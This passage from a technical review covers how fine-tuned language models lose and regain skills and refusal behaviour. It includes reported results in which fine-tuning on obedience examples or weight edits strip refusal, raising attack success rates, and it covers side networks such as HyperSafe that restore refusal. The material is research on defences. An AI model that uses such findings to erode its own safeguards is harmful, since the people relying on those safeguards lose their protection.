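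1. Give the model prompts that contain solved examples of the task, and record the average output of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer).
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Add up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect.

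Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral chat models on sequences of language tasks. While a derivative ran, they added the parent's function vector for an old task to the activations at one layer. This raised scores on HellaSwag, the test of sensible endings, by an average of 7.3 points in one set of experiments. In another case, subtracting the vector for the task the model had just learned raised its HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1.

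For Llama-2-7B, such a vector has only 4,096 numbers, which is very little room to store a skill, so it is more like a label for the skill the model should use. The subtraction result is more convincing because a vector for the new task is unlikely to contain the old skill. However, Jiang and colleagues tried five layers and reported the best one, so part of the gain may come from choosing the layer after seeing the results. Adding random vectors of the same length at the same five layers would show how much.

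Another result from Jiang and colleagues fits less well. After Llama-2-7B had learned a series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 58% to 47% with no examples in the prompt, but from 59% to 24% with five solved examples. Examples ought to make a task easier to recognise. Jiang and colleagues suggest that they now trigger the newly learned task instead. That is possible, but it would mean that a normally helpful prompt can fail to uncover an ability the model still has.

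### Birthdays of invented people

The best evidence that knowledge can survive a collapse in accuracy comes from a model whose training data the researchers fully controlled. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and city of employment. To create the parent model, they trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about the same people. They then fine-tuned the parent on questions about 20,000 people who were not in its training data.

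Within 150 steps of fine-tuning, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained the derivative on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining did not include the facts in the test, so a model that had lost them would have scored close to zero. The derivative scored nearly 100% when retrained from step 150 and 96% when retrained from the end of fine-tuning.

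Retraining changes the weights, so this isn't strictly a fixed-weight test, but keeping the tested facts out of the retraining serves the same purpose. Zheng and colleagues call the loss "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to lost "task alignment", which here means the ability to apply knowledge to a particular kind of task and is unrelated to safety. The remaining 4% may be real loss of knowledge.

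They also tried to recover the old answers without old data by subtracting part of the update made in the early epochs of fine-tuning. This is close to interpolation, but it leaves later changes in place. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with this method and with methods used during training.

| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
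| Subtracting 16% of the early update | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Subtracting 22% of the early update | 30.8 | 95.8 |
| Freezing the lowest seven layers, stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replaying 20% of the old questions | 76.9 | 99.9 |

Subtraction recovered only 13% to 22% of the lost accuracy, although retraining showed that nearly all the facts were still in the model. A poor result from moving the weights back is therefore not good evidence that a model has lost the knowledge.

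Freezing the lower layers also protected refusal. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples meant to teach absolute obedience raised its attack success rate to 99.8%, but only to 1.2% when the lowest six layers were frozen. Facts and refusal may share a mechanism, or freezing those layers may have stopped the model from learning obedience.

### HyperSafe: a side network that refuses

Two systems from 2026 leave the derivative's weights alone and attach a small extra network, one to restore safety and the other to restore skills. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, describe the safety version, which works like this:

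1. Run the derivative on 50 prompts from its own field and average its internal state at each layer. These averages are its activation fingerprint.
2. Give the fingerprint to a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network.
3. Load those weights into a side network, which is 3–4% of the derivative's size. The side network reads the derivative's internal states for each new prompt and gives a score λ from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).
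4. If λ is above the threshold of 0.5, return a refusal. Otherwise, let the derivative answer as usual.

Each layer of the side network mixes information from the derivative with the output of the side layer before it:

input = μ × (derivative's state, reduced in size) + (1 − μ) × previous side layer's output

The hypernetwork sets the share μ for each layer. Like the adapter translators of Arazzi and colleagues, it learns from many repaired models. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 22 datasets each. They then trained a side network for every derivative, using harmless prompts and about 7,000 safety examples from the BeaverTails collection. In each of three rounds, the hypernetwork learned from 18 derivatives and generated side networks for the other four, which gave 12 test derivatives per model. The table shows the average percentage of harmful prompts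 that led to a harmful answer.

| Model and test | Parent | Derivative | With HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, BeaverTails | 4.0 | 22.4 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA-3, AdvBench | 0.2 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-3, HEx-PHI | 4.0 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2, BeaverTails | 3.6 | 19.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2, AdvBench | 0.6 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2, HEx-PHI | 4.7 | 30.8 | 0.1 |

Average accuracy on the new tasks fell slightly, from 69.3% to 68.5% for LLaMA and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen. Retraining the LLaMA derivatives on a single safety example reduced harmful answers almost as much but cut accuracy to 54.0%.

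HyperSafe should pass harmless prompts to the derivative unchanged, so a real drop in accuracy on them means that the gate refused some. On news classification, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, which is consistent with the gate blocking about one article in 27, perhaps because news often describes violence. Aliev and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound harmful, which the gate would probably refuse more often.

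Without the side network, the derivative would answer harmful requests as before. The harmful rate also ended up below the parent's, so the side network must be adding something. The experiment does show that the derivative's internal states still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones well enough for another network to use. But those states represent the whole prompt, and a side network with roughly 300 million weights might learn to recognise dangerous requests from almost any good representation of text. Attaching one to a pretrained model that had never learned to refuse would test this. If it worked equally well, HyperSafe's success would not be evidence that the derivative's safety training had survived.

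The side network also depends little on exactly how fine-tuning damaged the model. One generated for a LoRA derivative, used unchanged on a model fully fine-tuned on the same data, cut harmful answers from 14.6% to 0.1%.

### HyperRepair: the same design for lost skills

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this design to general skills. To compute a derivative's fingerprint, it runs the parent and the derivative on the same 150 general prompts and subtracts the parent's average state from the derivative's at each layer. It records the difference as a direction and the logarithm of its length. If the parent's average is (2, 0) and the derivative's is (2, 3), the difference is (0, 3), recorded as the direction (0, 1) and log 3.

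The side network here corrects the derivative's answer instead of replacing it:

h_repaired = h + λ(x)·c

h is the derivative's final internal state, c is the correction, and λ(x) is the gate's value for prompt x. With h = (1, 2), c = (0.5, −1) and λ = 0.8, the repaired state is (1.4, 1.2). Training pushes λ toward 1 for general prompts and toward 0 for prompts from the derivative's own field, where the derivative should answer by itself.

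Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on each of 12 tasks. In the main test, they trained the hypernetwork on nine derivatives of each model and used it to repair the other three, which were fine-tuned to classify contracts, recognise requests to a voice assistant, and answer questions about passages. The repaired models reached 93.4% of their parents' scores across 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of the derivatives' scores on their own tasks.

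The derivatives scored about 82% of the parents' average before the repair and 93.4% after it, so HyperRepair closed a little over 60% of the gap. The averages below, calculated from the published scores, separate the 12 fixed-choice tests from the three that require written mathematics or code.

| Model and tests | Parent | Derivative | Repaired | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed-choice | 65.8 | 61.9 | 66.4 | 116% |
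| Qwen, mathematics and code | 53.1 | 22.2 | 40.0 | 58% |
| Llama, fixed-choice | 62.7 | 55.1 | 59.7 | 61% |
| Llama, mathematics and code | 34.7 | 5.8 | 17.2 | 40% |

Most of the damage was to written answers, as in the experiments of Joshi and colleagues, and the repair was less complete for those answers. On some fixed-choice tests, the repaired models did much better than their parents. For example, the Qwen model trained on passages scored 70.4% on hard science questions after repair, while the parent scored 51.4% and the unrepaired derivative 59.9%.

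The side networks had probably learned some of this from their training data, which included labelled examples for the same kinds of test: 889 of the science questions, 1,970 HellaSwag items and more than 21,000 general-knowledge questions. When Tang and colleagues gave every Qwen derivative the same side network, with no fingerprint, the average general score was only 2.24 points lower than with the full system. The full system had gained about 7 points, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from a correction that was not tailored to how fine-tuning had changed each model. That share of the improvement looks more like the effect of extra training than the recovery of a skill the derivative still had.

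### What the parallel proves

Side networks can repair both refusal and general skills, but this is only weak evidence that the two fail in the same way, because a side network can learn many kinds of tasks. The two systems also aren't independent discoveries, since HyperRepair builds on HyperSafe and Yibo Yang is an author of both papers.

HyperSafe determines whether the derivative should answer at all, while HyperRepair changes what it answers. The HyperSafe study also used aligned parents and measured harmful answers, whereas the HyperRepair study used pretrained parents and measured benchmark scores. Recovery of more than 100% with HyperSafe and about 60% with HyperRepair therefore can't show that refusal survives fine-tuning better than mathematical ability does.

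A fairer experiment would use one set of derivatives that had lost both general skills and refusal. Researchers could train one side network only on general skills and check whether refusal returned, then train another only on refusal and check whether mathematical ability returned. If each side network restored only what it was trained on, a common cause for the two losses would look less likely. Applying the same side networks to the undamaged parent would show how much ability they add.

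### Letting the parent answer

HyperRepair's gate may have trouble with a prompt that needs both an old skill and the new one, because training pushes it to treat each prompt as needing one or the other. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests such prompts. Its method runs both complete models, with the derivative writing a draft and the parent writing the final answer from the question, the draft and some instructions. For mathematics and code, the instructions tell the parent to keep the draft unless it contains a specific error or breaks a task requirement.

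In one example, the models had to find the remainder of a polynomial division and write only in lowercase. The parent used lowercase but got the arithmetic wrong, while the derivative got the right answer but used a capital R. With the derivative's draft in its prompt, the parent gave the right answer in lowercase. The table shows the method's average results in percent.

| Derivatives and test | Parent | Derivative | SFT-as-context |
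|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: competition problems | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Mathematics: following instructions | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Code: programming problems | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Code: following instructions | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Nutrition: replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

The method can outperform even a perfect choice between the two models' answers. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, it solved the problem and followed the rules 30.7% of the time, compared with 27.2% for always picking the better answer, which would require knowing the results in advance. *CPR for LLMs* (2026) switches between the models more finely, with a trained router that uses the derivative only for tokens where the parent would go wrong. In four combinations of model and field, this beat the derivative on its own task and fully recovered the general skills the derivative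 had lost.

Neither method tests what the derivative has retained, because the parent supplies the old skills in both. The derivative's draft supplies the new skill. When the parent read its own draft on nutrition instead of the derivative's, its average error stayed at about 36, compared with 18 for the full method.

Averaging the two models' probabilities for each next token, a simpler way to combine them, failed on nutrition. This averaging resembles interpolation at α = 0.5 when the first-order approximation holds. For a Gemma model, the parent replied in the user's language 96% of the time, the derivative 4% and the average only 11%. The derivatives gave the English word "contributes" such a high probability that it often remained the most likely choice after averaging. Interpolation might fail here for the same reason, but the researchers did not try it.

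SFT-as-context takes more compute and memory to run than interpolation, because it needs two models and two passes for every question, while a merged model needs no more than the derivative. At 16 bits per weight, two 7-billion-weight models take about 28 gigabytes of memory instead of 14, although a LoRA derivative can share most of its weights with the parent. The second pass is usually short. For competition mathematics it added 698 tokens to a draft of 13,814, but for English nutrition questions it added 823 to a draft of 415. But the method needs no access to weights, so it also works with closed models. Drafts from a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's nutrition error from 17.4 to 14.1, lower than either model achieved alone.

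Having the parent answer after reading the derivative's draft worked much less well for safety. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a test with seven models whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed by editing their weights, not by fine-tuning. The average attack success rate on HarmBench was 17.4% for the parents and 71.1% for the edited models. When the parents read the edited models' drafts before answering, the rate was 62.3%, which closed only 16% of the gap. The paper suggests that the instructions were partly responsible, since they asked the parent to check the draft against the task and did not mention safety. The parents' weights had not changed, so they complied because of what was in the prompt, not because they had lost the ability to refuse.
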